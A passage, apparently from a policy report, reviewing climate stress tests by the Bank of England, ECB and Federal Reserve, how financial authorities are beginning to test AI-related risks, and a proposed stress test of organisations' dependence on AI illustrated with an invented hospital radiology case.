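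An exercise with no consequences does not change a bank's incentive to keep making profitable loans that carry long-term risk. Giving up such a loan reduces income this year, while any losses from keeping it will probably come after the bank's present managers have left. A hurdle would also commit the supervisor in advance to treating some results as unacceptable. The CBES had no hurdle, so the Bank would not have been obliged to act on any result, however bad.

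The Bank partly conceded this in 2023. It said that gaps in measurement and in the rules left it uncertain whether banks and insurers had enough capital for future climate losses. It also asked how much proof a regulator should need before acting under such uncertainty, but did not answer.

I think the critics are right about delay, but their remedy is less convincing. Extra capital based on estimates that differ tenfold would fall on firms more or less at random. But a supervisor can penalise a firm for not knowing where its customers' factories are, even if the supervisor can't estimate what a flood would cost them.

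### What the Bank did with the results

The PRA could already judge firms against SS3/19, its April 2019 expectations for how banks and insurers should manage climate risk. It had given firms until the end of 2021 to meet these expectations as far as possible. The Bank used the CBES to see where participants fell short and gave each one feedback. In October 2022 the PRA wrote to chief executives, describing better and worse practice. It said that some firms had made considerable progress but that all needed to make more.

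The Bank held a conference on climate and capital in the same month. It received more than 60 papers in response to its call for research, but only a fraction of them addressed its questions about gaps in the capital rules. The report that followed in March 2023 changed no policy. It separated "capability gaps", where firms cannot measure a risk, from "regime gaps", where the rules would miss the risk even if firms could measure it, and it put capability gaps first. Critics were disappointed, and the environmental news site edie titled its article *Disappointing Bank of England delays climate risk related changes to frameworks*.

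The Bank's most important decision for a slow risk was not to lengthen the period that capital requirements cover. Those requirements mostly cover losses over one year, and bank stress tests typically cover three to five years. Supporters of a longer period said it would make firms prepare earlier and would avoid a sudden jump in requirements when a distant risk came within the period. The Bank replied that capital has to last only until a firm can raise more, and that raising it should take no longer after a climate loss than after any other. A longer period would also make the estimates less certain and the requirements higher, and insurers might respond by withdrawing cover.

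This is a persuasive argument about solvency. A bank that renews a five-year loan six times needs capital mainly to cover the renewal that goes wrong. But the argument depends on the missing resource being money, which a sound bank can raise within months. An institution that has lost its trained staff to AI could not replace them that quickly.

The Bank of England also said it would not launch another climate exercise in the near term, so that firms could absorb its feedback. In September 2025 its web page *Climate-scenario analysis and stress testing* listed no exercise after the CBES, and the Financial Policy Committee was still considering how to include climate risk in stress tests. Without a second exercise, nobody can check whether the tenfold disagreement between lenders has narrowed.

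The PRA revised its expectations on December 3, 2025, replacing SS3/19 with *SS5/25* (2025), which gives more detail on what boards should oversee and how firms should use scenarios in their decisions. Firms had asked for more clarity, and none of the 59 responses to the PRA's draft challenged the case for acting.

The PRA softened several points after that consultation, as it explains in *PS25/25* (2025). Firms now have to understand the uncertainty in their data, not quantify it, as the draft had required. Their substitutes for missing data have to be appropriate, but no longer cautious. Analysis of the distant future can rely more on narrative and less on precise numbers. The last change is sensible, since a precise loss figure for 2050 is of little use. But the second removes a useful incentive, because a firm that must assume the worst about a building it has no data on has a reason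 to find out more.

The PRA gave firms six months to compare their practice with the new expectations and write a plan for closing the gaps, though they did not have to close them in that time. Supervisors would not ask to see the reviews or plans before June 2026, almost four and a half years after the original deadline.

### Whether practice or lending changed

The Bank said in 2022 that the CBES had "spurred on" firms' efforts to manage climate risk. This is plausible because participants had to examine their largest customers one by one, which many had never done. But the Bank did not compare participants with similar firms that did not take part, and all large firms were also under pressure from SS3/19, investors and campaigners.

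Three years later, the PRA's *CP10/25* (2025), the consultation paper for the new expectations, reported that most banks had no measures of climate risk and had not decided how much of it they were willing to take. Many firms considered the risk immaterial without having assessed it adequately. Some banks were further along with scenario analysis than others, but none had made it a fully working tool. This finding has no exceptions, so it presumably includes the seven banks in the CBES.

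Insurers had done somewhat better. Most ran several climate scenarios and had included climate in their statements of how much risk they would accept. Yet the PRA found little evidence that they used the results in decisions, beyond including them in a required risk assessment. The PRA had also reported in January 2025 that many firms could not say what their scenario exercises were for.

Firms made the most progress on governance, such as deciding which committee is responsible for climate risk. This is also the easiest change, because it does not require a bank to turn down loans.

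The PRA's reviews assess how firms manage risk and do not measure whether CBES participants lent differently afterwards. The best evidence on lending comes from France, where the supervisor ran a voluntary pilot exercise in 2020, also without capital consequences. A 2023 working paper by Larissa Fuchs, Huyen Nguyen and colleagues, *Climate Stress Tests, Bank Lending, and the Transition to the Carbon-Neutral Economy*, found that banks in the pilot later lent more to high-emission companies but charged them higher interest rates. The banks also gathered new information about climate risk and lent more for green purposes.

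This suggests that an exploratory exercise can affect what banks charge for loans, as one would hope if they had learned something. It did not make them stop lending to polluters. However, the banks had volunteered, so they may already have been planning to take climate risk more seriously.

### The European Central Bank's 2022 test

The European Central Bank (ECB) must by law run a stress test every year on the banks it supervises, and in 2022 it met this duty with a climate exercise. The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) covered 104 banks. They answered a questionnaire about their methods and reported how much they earned from high-emission industries. Only the 41 more advanced banks had to estimate losses.

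Those banks worked through several scenarios of different lengths. Three ran for 30 years and resembled the CBES scenarios, including in bringing forward damage from 2050–2080, but the ECB let banks change their balance sheets as conditions changed. Balance sheets stayed fixed in the shorter scenarios. One lasted three years and had a sudden rise in carbon prices, and two lasted one year, one with a flood and the other with a drought and extreme heat.

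Losses in the three shorter scenarios came to about €70 billion. Alvarez & Marsal's *ECB Climate Stress Test 2022 Results* (2022), a consultancy's summary, compares this with €308 billion of credit losses in the previous year's capital test. The ECB itself warned that €70 billion significantly understated the risk:

- The scenarios contained no recession. In the three-year scenario the EU economy still grew by 7.4%, compared with 10.5% without the shock.
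- Banks' data and models captured climate risk only crudely, and many models barely reacted to the shocks.
- Supervisors did not correct the banks' figures upwards, as they may do in a capital test.
- The exercise covered only about a third of the 41 banks' exposures.

Partial coverage alone could explain much of the gap. If the other two-thirds of exposures lost money at the same rate, the total would be around €210 billion. They would probably lose less, because the ECB had chosen exposures relevant to climate risk.

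Despite these warnings, some in the industry used the mild results to argue against higher capital for climate risk. People can treat a small loss as a pass even when a test has no hurdle. According to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*, the ECB said it would consider adding a severe downturn to later climate tests.

The banks did much worse in the assessment of their methods than the loss figure suggested. On a four-colour scale, one bank scored green, 36 yellow, 53 amber and 14 red. About 60% had no well-integrated framework for climate stress tests. Only 20% considered climate risk when granting loans, according to the LMA, a trade association for the loan market. Yet on average the banks earned more than 60% of their interest income from non-financial companies in the 22 industries with the highest emissions.

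Each bank received its own assessment and a comparison with its peers, and the ECB expected it to act on them. The findings also entered the annual supervisory review, which the ECB uses to set each bank's capital requirement, but only as qualitative evidence. When the ECB announced the results, it said they would have no direct effect on its capital guidance to banks "this year", which left open whether they would in later years.

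### The Federal Reserve's 2023 pilot

The American exercise was smaller and had even fewer consequences. Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo took part. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) states that the exercise had no implications for the banks' capital or supervision.

In the part of the pilot on physical damage, the banks estimated what a severe hurricane would do within a year to their loans on homes and commercial property, first with borrowers' existing insurance and then with none. They repeated the exercise for a disaster of their own choice. In the other part, they compared the NGFS's Current Policies and Net Zero 2050 scenarios over ten years for loans to companies and loans on commercial property.

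| | ECB, 2022 | Federal Reserve, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 banks, of which 41 estimated losses | Six large banks |
| Length of scenarios | 1, 3 and 30 years | 1 year for physical damage, 10 years for the transition |
| Balance sheet | Fixed, except in the 30-year scenarios | Fixed |
| Main figures | €70 billion of losses, and a score for each bank's methods | Chance of default, and share of the loan lost in a default |
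| Consequences | Individual feedback and a place in the annual supervisory review | None for capital or supervision |

The Federal Reserve accepted less rigorous models in its pilot than it would in a capital test. *Governance and Risk Management*, a chapter of the pilot's results, explains that banks could use models they had not fully validated, provided they did not also rely on them for everyday decisions. This let banks experiment, but a bank could finish the pilot with models that its own rules barred it from using for real loans.

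Most of the banks put new inputs into their existing credit models, which assume that borrowers will behave in a changed climate as they did in the past. They lacked basic facts about buildings and insurance cover, and often bought data and models from outside firms whose methods they could not inspect. The Federal Reserve reported that the banks said they intended to make climate scenarios part of their risk management over time, but that the uncertainty made it hard to know how.

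### The withdrawal from the NGFS

The Federal Reserve left the NGFS on January 17, 2025, just over four years after joining and three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. It said the network's work had expanded into matters outside the Fed's legal mandate. That October, the Fed and two other federal regulators withdrew the principles for managing climate risk at large banks that they had issued two years earlier.

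No law had required the pilot, so the Federal Reserve was legally free to drop the subject. By contrast, Congress requires it to stress test large banks for losses in a recession, and those tests have continued through several changes of government. However, a legal duty is better at keeping a test running than at ensuring that its results have consequences. In 2026, the Federal Reserve still ran its capital test but left banks' buffers unchanged.

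Politics is only part of the explanation, because the Bank of England stayed in the NGFS and did not repeat its exercise either. A voluntary exercise on a slow risk is also easy to put off. This is a serious weakness when the risk can be seen mainly by comparing one exercise with the next.

Banks may retain some of what they learned after the supervisor loses interest. Several of the six American banks had already taken part in climate exercises abroad, and a bank that operates in London or Frankfurt still has to satisfy supervisors there, though a bank with only domestic business doesn't face that pressure.

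### What a hurdle makes banks do

In early 2009, investors did not know which large American banks were solvent. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest against a deeper recession, and the banks' projected losses for 2009 and 2010 came to about $600 billion. The hurdle was a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6% at the end of 2010, with common equity of at least 4%. Regulators published the results by name on May 7, and ten banks had to add about $75 billion in capital in total, including $33.9 billion at Bank of America.

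The ten had a month to produce a plan and six months to carry it out. Wells Fargo began selling new shares almost at once, and Bank of America sold shares and part of its stake in a Chinese bank. By November, all but GMAC, a car-finance company, had raised what they needed without more public money. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, later called the test one of the turning points of the crisis.

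The speed is remarkable compared with the CBES, but the hurdle alone does not explain the test's success. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, which made private investors less afraid to buy shares. The test also dealt with losses that were already under way, on loans that banks had decades of experience in modelling.

A bank can also clear a hurdle by lending less instead of raising money. A bank with £45 million of capital and £500 million of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 9%. If it has to reach 10%, it can either raise £5 million from shareholders or reduce its lending until its risk-weighted assets fall to £450 million.

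In 2011 and 2012, the European Banking Authority told a group of large banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9%. In *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (2019), Reint Gropp, Thomas Mosk and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones outside the group. The banks in the group raised their ratios mostly by shrinking their risk-weighted assets rather than by adding equity. Companies that depended on them for credit then invested less and grew more slowly. The 9% requirement was not a stress test, but it shows how banks may respond when they have to reach a ratio by a deadline.

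American stress tests had a similar but milder effect. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that tested banks reduced lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. In *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), Kristle Cortés, Yuliya Demyanyk and colleagues found that the banks the tests affected most raised interest rates where they had branches and pulled back from risky areas where they had none. Total lending to small businesses did not fall, because smaller banks took over some of their customers.

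A capital test is partly meant to reduce lending to risky borrowers, so not all of this reduction is harmful. The harm depends on whether those borrowers can get loans elsewhere. In the second round of the CBES, banks recognised that smaller borrowers might fail if every lender withdrew at once. Applying a hurdle to all banks on the same day would make such a withdrawal more likely.

A test's consequences also affect the estimates banks submit. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the European stress tests of 2014 and 2016. They calculated how much each bank's projected losses would have risen in the 2016 scenario if it had kept its 2014 models. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks facing the largest increases. The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors used it in setting capital. This supports the Bank of England's caution,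 because climate models are harder to check than ordinary credit models and leave a bank far more room to choose a convenient answer.

### Between no consequence and a capital charge

Supervisors have many options besides private feedback and a hurdle, and several of them do not need a reliable estimate of losses.

| Consequence | What triggers it | Needs a reliable loss estimate? |
|---|---|---|
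| Private feedback and a required plan | Weak methods or missing data | No |
| Published scores for named firms | Taking part | No, if the score covers methods only |
| A fine | Missing a deadline for required work | No |
| Extra capital for poor risk management | A supervisor's judgement that the firm cannot control the risk | Only roughly |
| A limit on lending to one industry or area | Exposure above a ceiling | Only roughly |
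| Higher capital for certain loans, or for all banks | A judgement that the loans or the system are riskier | Yes |

In November 2025 the ECB fined the Spanish bank Abanca €187,650 for failing to complete an assessment of its climate risks on time. The sum is trivial for a bank, but the ECB only had to show that the work was late to justify it, which required no climate forecast.

Extra capital for poor risk management follows a similar logic. The Bank of England said in 2023 that good controls can reduce the capital a firm needs for climate risk, and that a firm without them might need more. Supervisors can already adjust an individual bank's capital requirement to cover risks that the standard rules miss. If they charged for poor risk management this way, a firm could lower its requirement by improving its data and controls, whereas a charge based on the firm's own loss estimate would reward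 it for estimating smaller losses.

The Bank also raised the possibility of limits on concentration, which may cope better with uncertainty than capital requirements for individual firms. For example, a supervisor could allow a bank with £1,000 million of mortgages to have no more than £50 million on homes in places that flood. The supervisor would need to know where the homes are, but not how much value they will lose by 2050. Choosing the limit would still be difficult, and a low one could leave families in those places unable to sell or remortgage. The Bank said that before using limits it would have to consider such side effects and work out how to set the limits when future government policy is unclear.

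The strongest consequence would be higher capital requirements for a whole industry or for every bank. These could give the most protection, but would also do the most damage if supervisors set them wrongly. The Bank observed that side effects might be smaller if firms had longer to adjust, which is a reason to announce a consequence well before it applies. A supervisor could give only feedback after the first exercise, publish scores for firms' methods after the second, and require extra capital after the third from any firm that still could not measure its exposure.

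## How financial authorities test for AI risk so far

Financial authorities have begun to include AI in their exercises, mostly as the cause of a sudden shock such as a stock market crash or a cyberattack. The Bank of England is adding AI to the kinds of test it already runs, and has not committed to a separate test for AI. Some members of Parliament thought the Bank was moving too slowly.

### Parliament's request for AI stress tests

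The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which examines the work of the Treasury and the Bank of England, opened its *AI in financial services* inquiry on February 3, 2025, and published its report on January 20, 2026. The report criticised the Bank for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It said that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. The committee was therefore not asking for a test of slow change.

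The Bank replied in a letter dated April 1, which the committee published on April 16. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), by then deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" label and pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles for managing models, its regular survey of AI use and its meetings with firms. The Bank was watching AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, AI in trading, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. Breeden said financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly.

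Breeden agreed that stress tests were a valuable way to study AI but did not promise one devoted to it. The Bank was instead analysing a range of possible effects of AI on the economy and financial markets so that its wider stress tests would cover them. It was also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests and working with foreign counterparts to simulate markets in which AI agents trade.

Much of what the letter lists is monitoring and consultation, so the committee's complaint had some basis. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was fairly pleased with the Bank and much less so with the Treasury. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let financial regulators directly oversee their services to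 the financial system. The rules for this had existed since November 2024, but by April the Treasury had not designated any companies. The Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), told the committee in a letter on July 9 that he expected the first designations within days.

### A crash in AI share prices

AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compared with about a quarter in 2022. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England described a scenario in which investors lose confidence that AI will deliver the productivity and profits they expect. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the dollar weakens, and the gap between companies' borrowing rates and the rates on safe government debt widens by 3.5 percentage points.

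UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points as a result. Higher corporate borrowing costs account for 1.1 points of that fall and share prices for 0.8. Bank staff compared the damage with the scenarios in the 2025 capital test and a 2024 desk-based test. Those scenarios were at least as severe, and UK banks had survived them. The comparison was quick because no bank had to submit new figures.

The result depends on government bond markets continuing to work well, as they do in the scenario. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious otherwise.

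The scenario concerns money invested in AI and barely covers firms' use of it. The insurer that had cut its claims assessors from 100 to 20 would lose no more in this crash than a fully staffed rival with the same investments, unless the crash bankrupted its AI supplier.

### The system-wide exploratory scenario

According to the Bank of England's *Stress testing* page, a system-wide exploratory scenario tests how a bad scenario would affect a particular market or the whole financial system. Banks, insurers, fund managers and other firms work through the same events. From the start, the exercise focuses mainly on how firms' plans interact, whereas in the CBES the Bank used a second round to check whether participants' plans conflicted.

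The Bank has completed one such exercise and then began exploring changes to the market in which investors borrow against UK government bonds. It launched a second in December 2025 on private markets, which consist mainly of private equity, where funds buy whole companies, and private credit, where funds lend to companies directly. The 46 participants include 17 managers of such funds, as well as banks and large investors.

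The Bank of England first collected data on more than 520 UK companies that these managers own or lend to. The companies have combined revenue of over £230 billion, and the typical one owes about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and similar deductions. The next stage is to find out what the companies' owners and lenders would do in a severe downturn.

An invented example shows why they need to answer together. A software company owes £60 million to a private credit fund, and the loan falls due in the middle of the downturn. The company's owner plans to wait for the fund to extend the loan. The fund will extend it only if the owner puts in another £10 million, and the bank that finances the fund plans to lend it less. Each plan looks prudent on its own, but the company goes bankrupt if all three parties follow their plans.

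*Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026) describes a five-year downturn that begins when world trade breaks apart. Inflation and Bank Rate both reach 7%, shares fall by 35%, and the UK has its deepest recession since 2008. The scenario ends in 2030, by which time half of the private credit loans will have fallen due, so the Bank can study how companies would replace them.

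AI is a secondary part of the scenario, and published accounts of its role differ. Lyon reports that AI disrupts software companies faster than before. An October 2026 Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal reports that AI companies lose value and AI development is held back. Both could happen at once if existing AI tools took customers from software firms while investors gave up on the companies developing new ones. The difference matters to a lender because the first effect hurts established software companies and the second hurts AI developers. In both accounts, AI changes the value of a fund's investments, but neither includes the fund manager's own ability to work without AI.

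In October the Bank had not yet decided whether its next system-wide exercise would be about AI. Among AI dangers, officials worried most about a collapse in share prices, weak cyber defences and trading agents that all react alike, so even an exercise about AI might well begin with one of these.

### Cloud failures and cyberattacks

The Bank of England's operational tests come closer to testing what a firm could do without its technology. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes an exploratory exercise that the most important firms join voluntarily, in rotation. The exercise aims to find weaknesses across the sector, test whether firms can respond to a disruption and recover from it, and help them manage such risks better.

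Two earlier tests, then called cyber stress tests, covered corrupted data in a retail payment system in 2022 and disruption to wholesale financial services in 2024. The first showed that banks should plan both to find another way to make payments and to limit the harm while payments are down, for example by giving customers credit. Although the test was exploratory and no firm could fail it, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee used it to revise an official standard, its "impact tolerance" for payments, which is the amount of disruption the committee will accept.

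The 2026 test, launched in April, covers the loss of a cloud computing provider and disruption at other suppliers. The Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs also simulated a failure at a global cloud company in October.

Business Quarter reports that the 2027 test will use a scenario about frontier AI (the most capable models available) to examine how firms and the wider sector would respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The authorities were also due to rehearse in December 2026 how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

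The Bank of England had already set out three possible futures for AI and cyber risk in July.

| | AI and cyber defences | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | AI gains little new ability to attack, what it has spreads slowly, and firms adapt in time | Constant repairs to software, which sometimes cause outages, and reliance on a few AI suppliers |
| Middle case | AI improves but still can't reliably attack well-defended targets by itself, and large firms adapt better than others | One failure at a shared supplier disrupts many firms |
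| Worst case | AI improves fast, attackers soon get it, and firms adapt too slowly | A cyber event that affects the whole system |

By November, at least one of these conditions had worsened. The Bank of England reported on November 26 that frontier AI had continued to improve since July, notably in AI agents and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models are one way attackers could get dangerous capabilities. The Bank also warned that "common and critical dependencies can intensify disruption", and that AI was linking financial firms more closely because they use the same technologies and suppliers.

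A common dependency is a supplier, piece of software or other service that many firms rely on. If it fails, they all have trouble at the same time, and the supplier may be unable to help every customer at once. In the Bank's middle case, a supplier might instead shut down a shared service as a precaution, which would affect its customers in much the same way. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the Bank's tests would probably have to pay more attention to disruption that hits several firms and their suppliers together.

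The number of AI suppliers a bank uses doesn't show how well it could work without AI. A bank can buy AI from three suppliers and have nobody left who could check a loan application without it. Another might use only one supplier but keep enough trained staff to manage without AI for months. The first bank would look safer in a count of suppliers, but it would be worse off if a security flaw or a court order affected all AI systems of the same type.

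An operational test might reveal this problem, depending on how long the outage lasts. The insurer with 20 assessors receives 1,000 claims a day and can settle 200 of them without AI, so after a two-day outage it has 1,600 unsettled claims. If it can handle 1,250 a day once the AI is back, it clears the backlog in a little over six working days, and the test shows only a minor delay. After six months without AI, or about 125 working days, the backlog would reach 100,000. An insurer that could settle 80% of its claims without AI would have a backlog of 25,000 over the same period, which is bad but perhaps manageable with overtime and temporary staff.

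### Simulated traders

If many investment firms let AI agents trade for them, the agents might all sell the same assets when prices fall, pushing prices down further. Economists call this herding. Breeden said the Bank wanted to learn under what conditions it would happen, and whether giving the agents different objectives could prevent it.

One attempt is Project Logos, in which the Bank is working with the London innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act as portfolio managers in an artificial market so that central banks can observe how the models behave.

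This method observes how AI agents behave in a simulation, whereas the CBES relied on participants to predict their own behaviour. Researchers can run an agent through the same crash a thousand times, changing one condition at a time. But the agents tested may behave differently from those firms eventually use, especially if a newer model replaces them within months.

The simulation lets the Bank of England study the danger of unsupervised AI trading before the practice is common. According to the Bank, trading firms have so far used the more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, help with coding and other lower-risk tasks, and seldom to trade without supervision. The Bank expects that firms might rely on AI for trading decisions if it began to outperform older models. But the simulation examines how agents behave, so it will not show whether a firm still employs people who could take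 over from them.

### Work by other authorities

In the record reviewed here, international bodies have so far mainly issued guidance. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies and which Bailey chairs, published twelve draft "sound practices" for AI in finance in June 2026. One covers cyber risk and includes early lessons from frontier AI. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which the Bank chairs jointly with the US Treasury, plans to do much more on AI. Banks can use such guidance to prepare for an AI failure, but somebody has to test whether the preparations work.

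The ECB published two long articles on AI in its November 2026 review. One is about how AI adoption by banks and the wider economy affects financial stability, and the other is about the link between AI and cyber risk. The first subject could include dependence that grows over time, but studying adoption does not require any bank to estimate how it would cope without AI.

### Trigger, horizon and measure

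The exercises in the UK record differ in what starts the trouble, how long it lasts and what the authorities want to find out.

| Exercise | Trigger | Horizon | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share-price scenario | Investors lose confidence in AI profits | Six quarters for the fall in shares | Damage to UK output, compared with earlier bank tests |
| Private-markets exercise | World trade breaks apart | Five years, to 2030 | Effects on companies, and what owners and lenders do |
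| 2026 operational test | A cloud provider and other suppliers fail | The disruption and recovery | Firms' response and the effect on financial stability |
| 2027 operational test | Disruption related to frontier AI | The disruption and recovery | Firms' response and how they restore services |
| Authorities' exercise, December 2026 | Several AI-related incidents at once | The incidents | Coordination between authorities |
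| Project Logos | Conditions in a simulated market | The length of each simulation | How AI portfolio managers behave |

None of the six tests follows dependence on AI as it builds over years. The longest lasts five years, and its participants estimate the effects of a recession. Repeated operational tests might reveal a trend, but the Bank chooses a new subject and rotates the participants each time, so the results will be hard to compare.

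The Bank's survey of AI use is better suited to tracking a trend. It runs every two years, and the fourth was due in 2026. The Financial Policy Committee also plans to monitor surveys of AI adoption, labour market data and advances in the technology. These sources could show that insurers use more AI and employ fewer assessors, but not whether the remaining assessors could still do the job.

The Bank came closest to addressing dependence on AI in its best-case scenario for cyber risk. In that scenario, firms stay ahead of attackers by using frontier AI to find and fix their weaknesses, but in doing so they come to rely on a handful of AI suppliers. A supervisor who watched only for cyber incidents would see few and have little reason to look further.

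Direct oversight of AI suppliers might have a similar side effect. Suppose an insurer that receives 1,000 claims a day has an unaided capacity of 60%, and its AI is down two days a year. It falls behind by 400 claims each day, or 800 a year. Better oversight reduces the outages to one day a year, so the insurer trusts the AI more and cuts staff until its unaided capacity is 20%. It still falls behind by 800 claims a year, but all on one day, and a long outage would create twice the backlog it would have before. Nobody knows whether insurers would react this way, but making a supplier more reliable reduces the benefit of keeping a substitute.

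The Bank has raised the possibility of a "stand-in facility" for services that are critical to financial stability, which could provide a minimum level of service while the normal systems are down. If the facility ran without AI, it would deliberately preserve some ability to provide those services without it.

### Scenarios for the longer term

The Bank's AI scenarios are much less developed than the NGFS's climate scenarios. The three futures for cyber risk resemble the NGFS's policy stories because each rests on different assumptions about what people and technology will do. But they are described only in words, so a bank could not calculate a loss from them.

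The wider analysis that Breeden described may go further. It concerns the "range and distribution" of plausible outcomes for the economy and markets, which suggests that the Bank of England, unlike the NGFS, might attach rough likelihoods to them. But the analysis is meant to guide the Bank's own thinking. The Bank has at least named the main things that such scenarios would have to include: how fast companies can build AI infrastructure, whether investors will pay for it, what AI can do, and when businesses and households choose to adopt it.

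Even the third of these is hard to project a few years ahead. The research organisation METR tracks AI progress by the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 it estimated a doubling around every four months since 2023. The best models in the Bank's July report could complete 16-hour tasks half the time. After three more years, that length would reach about 565 hours (14 working weeks) if it doubled every seven months, or about 8,200 hours (roughly four working years) if it doubled every four months. These three-year projections differ by a factor of more than 14, while the NGFS's carbon prices for 2050 differ by a factor of just over three across its models and regions.

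## How an exploratory test of AI dependence could be built

An AI dependence test is still a proposal. Building one from the CBES means deciding what to copy and what to replace. An invented case outside finance illustrates these choices. In this case, ten hospital groups in one country rely on AI to help read X-rays, CT scans and other medical images.

Each group receives 4,000 scans a day. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, can read 40 a day without AI, so a group would need 100 radiologists to read them all unaided. It employs 80 because AI speeds up their work. Its unaided capacity is therefore 80%, and each radiologist adds one percentage point.

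The numbers are made up, but hospitals do face pressure to rely on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening in which AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A hospital manager who saw those results would want the AI and might later wonder why the department still needed so many radiologists. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are already adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

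The CBES measured losses in pounds, whereas a hospital test would count unread scans, with a separate count of urgent ones. The Bank of England tested banks and insurers together, and a hospital test should likewise include the agencies that supply temporary radiologists and the companies that read scans remotely, because the hospitals' plans will depend on them. Groups should also assess each type of scan separately, much as banks had to examine their largest borrowers one by one, because a group might cope without AI on scans for broken wrists but not on breast screening.

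### Three scenarios

The CBES scenarios differed mainly in when governments acted. The same idea gives three scenarios for hospitals.

| | Early limits | Late limits | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBES scenario it copies | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
| Rule | From the start, each group must keep an unaided capacity of 80% | None for three years, then a ban at a month's notice | None |
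| Why the AI stops | A model that all ten groups use fails in year six | The regulator bans AI reading after a series of missed cancers | A model that all ten groups use fails in year six |
| Radiologists left in each group at that point | 80 | 70 | 60 |

The early rule limits dependence but leaves groups free to use as much AI as they like. A rule against using AI would harm patients' health. In the Swedish trial, going back to ordinary reading would have meant finding 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women screened.

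The analogy is weakest in the No Limits scenario. Unchecked warming does damage whatever banks do, and the damage grows with the temperature. Dependence on AI may do no damage until the AI fails or somebody withdraws it. If the AI never stopped working, No Limits would be the cheapest of the three scenarios, and the groups under early limits would have paid for radiologists they did not need.

The ranking of the scenarios would therefore depend heavily on the failure that the organisers wrote into them. The Bank had a similar problem when it wrote a recession into Late Action and participants reported larger losses there. Organisers of a hospital test could run No Limits with and without the failure and publish both results. That would show what the groups save in an ordinary year and what they could lose in a year when the failure occurs.

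### What could take the place of physics and a carbon price

Climate scenarios can rely on physics to link emissions to temperature, and the CBES summed up climate policy in one number, a carbon price, that every bank could apply to its borrowers. A test of AI dependence would have no law of nature to link an AI model's ability to the number of radiologists a hospital keeps.

Measures of AI capability are the obvious candidates. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, originally based its model on METR's measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they looked for something better because nobody knows what task length, if any, would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's programmers. They added two other measures, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies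 and how much revenue those companies earn.

The task-length measure is also becoming less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for a leading model early that year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks left that were hard for the best models.

All three measures are only distantly related to staffing in a radiology department. Better AI doesn't eliminate a post there until a regulator approves it, a hospital buys it and a manager decides not to fill a vacancy.

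A price might work better. It would be the cost of keeping the last radiologist required by a limit on dependence, just as the carbon price is the cost of the last tonne avoided. Suppose a group under the 80% rule would otherwise have cut its staff to 60, and a radiologist costs £150,000 a year. The rule makes the group keep 20 more radiologists, which costs £3 million a year, or £150,000 for each percentage point of unaided capacity. Organisers could publish a path for this price, which would represent the combined effect of all policies that discourage dependence, including staffing rules and training subsidies.

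The price alone would still not produce a scenario. The NGFS can calculate emissions from a carbon price because its models include the costs of coal plants, solar farms and much else. The organisers of a hospital test would need a similar model of how employers respond when losing skills becomes expensive, and would have to build it almost from nothing. When the think tank CFG wrote a set of AI scenarios, it started from 25 factors that might shape the future of AI, which suggests the field is far from agreeing on one or two.

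Without a comparable driver, organisers can specify the dependence directly. They would tell each group that a quarter of its radiologists had gone, without deriving that figure from a forecast of AI progress. This is enough to test how well the groups would cope, but not to check whether the scenario makes sense as a whole. A scenario about radiologists alone would miss that AI good enough to replace a quarter of them might also have replaced the schedulers and secretaries whom the hospital would need in an emergency. It would also be hard to combine with a test of banks or power companies. Still, the NGFS's experience with the Kotz paper is a reason not to wait for an elaborate chain of models, since one weak equation can spoil the final results.

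Groups can also work backwards from failure, a method that bank supervisors call a reverse stress test. Suppose 1,200 of a group's 4,000 daily scans are urgent, and reading them without AI takes 30 radiologists, plus more to cover nights and holidays. The group then knows that its staff must never fall below that total, however fast AI improves. It needs forecasts only to estimate how soon staffing might fall to that level.

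### A horizon in years

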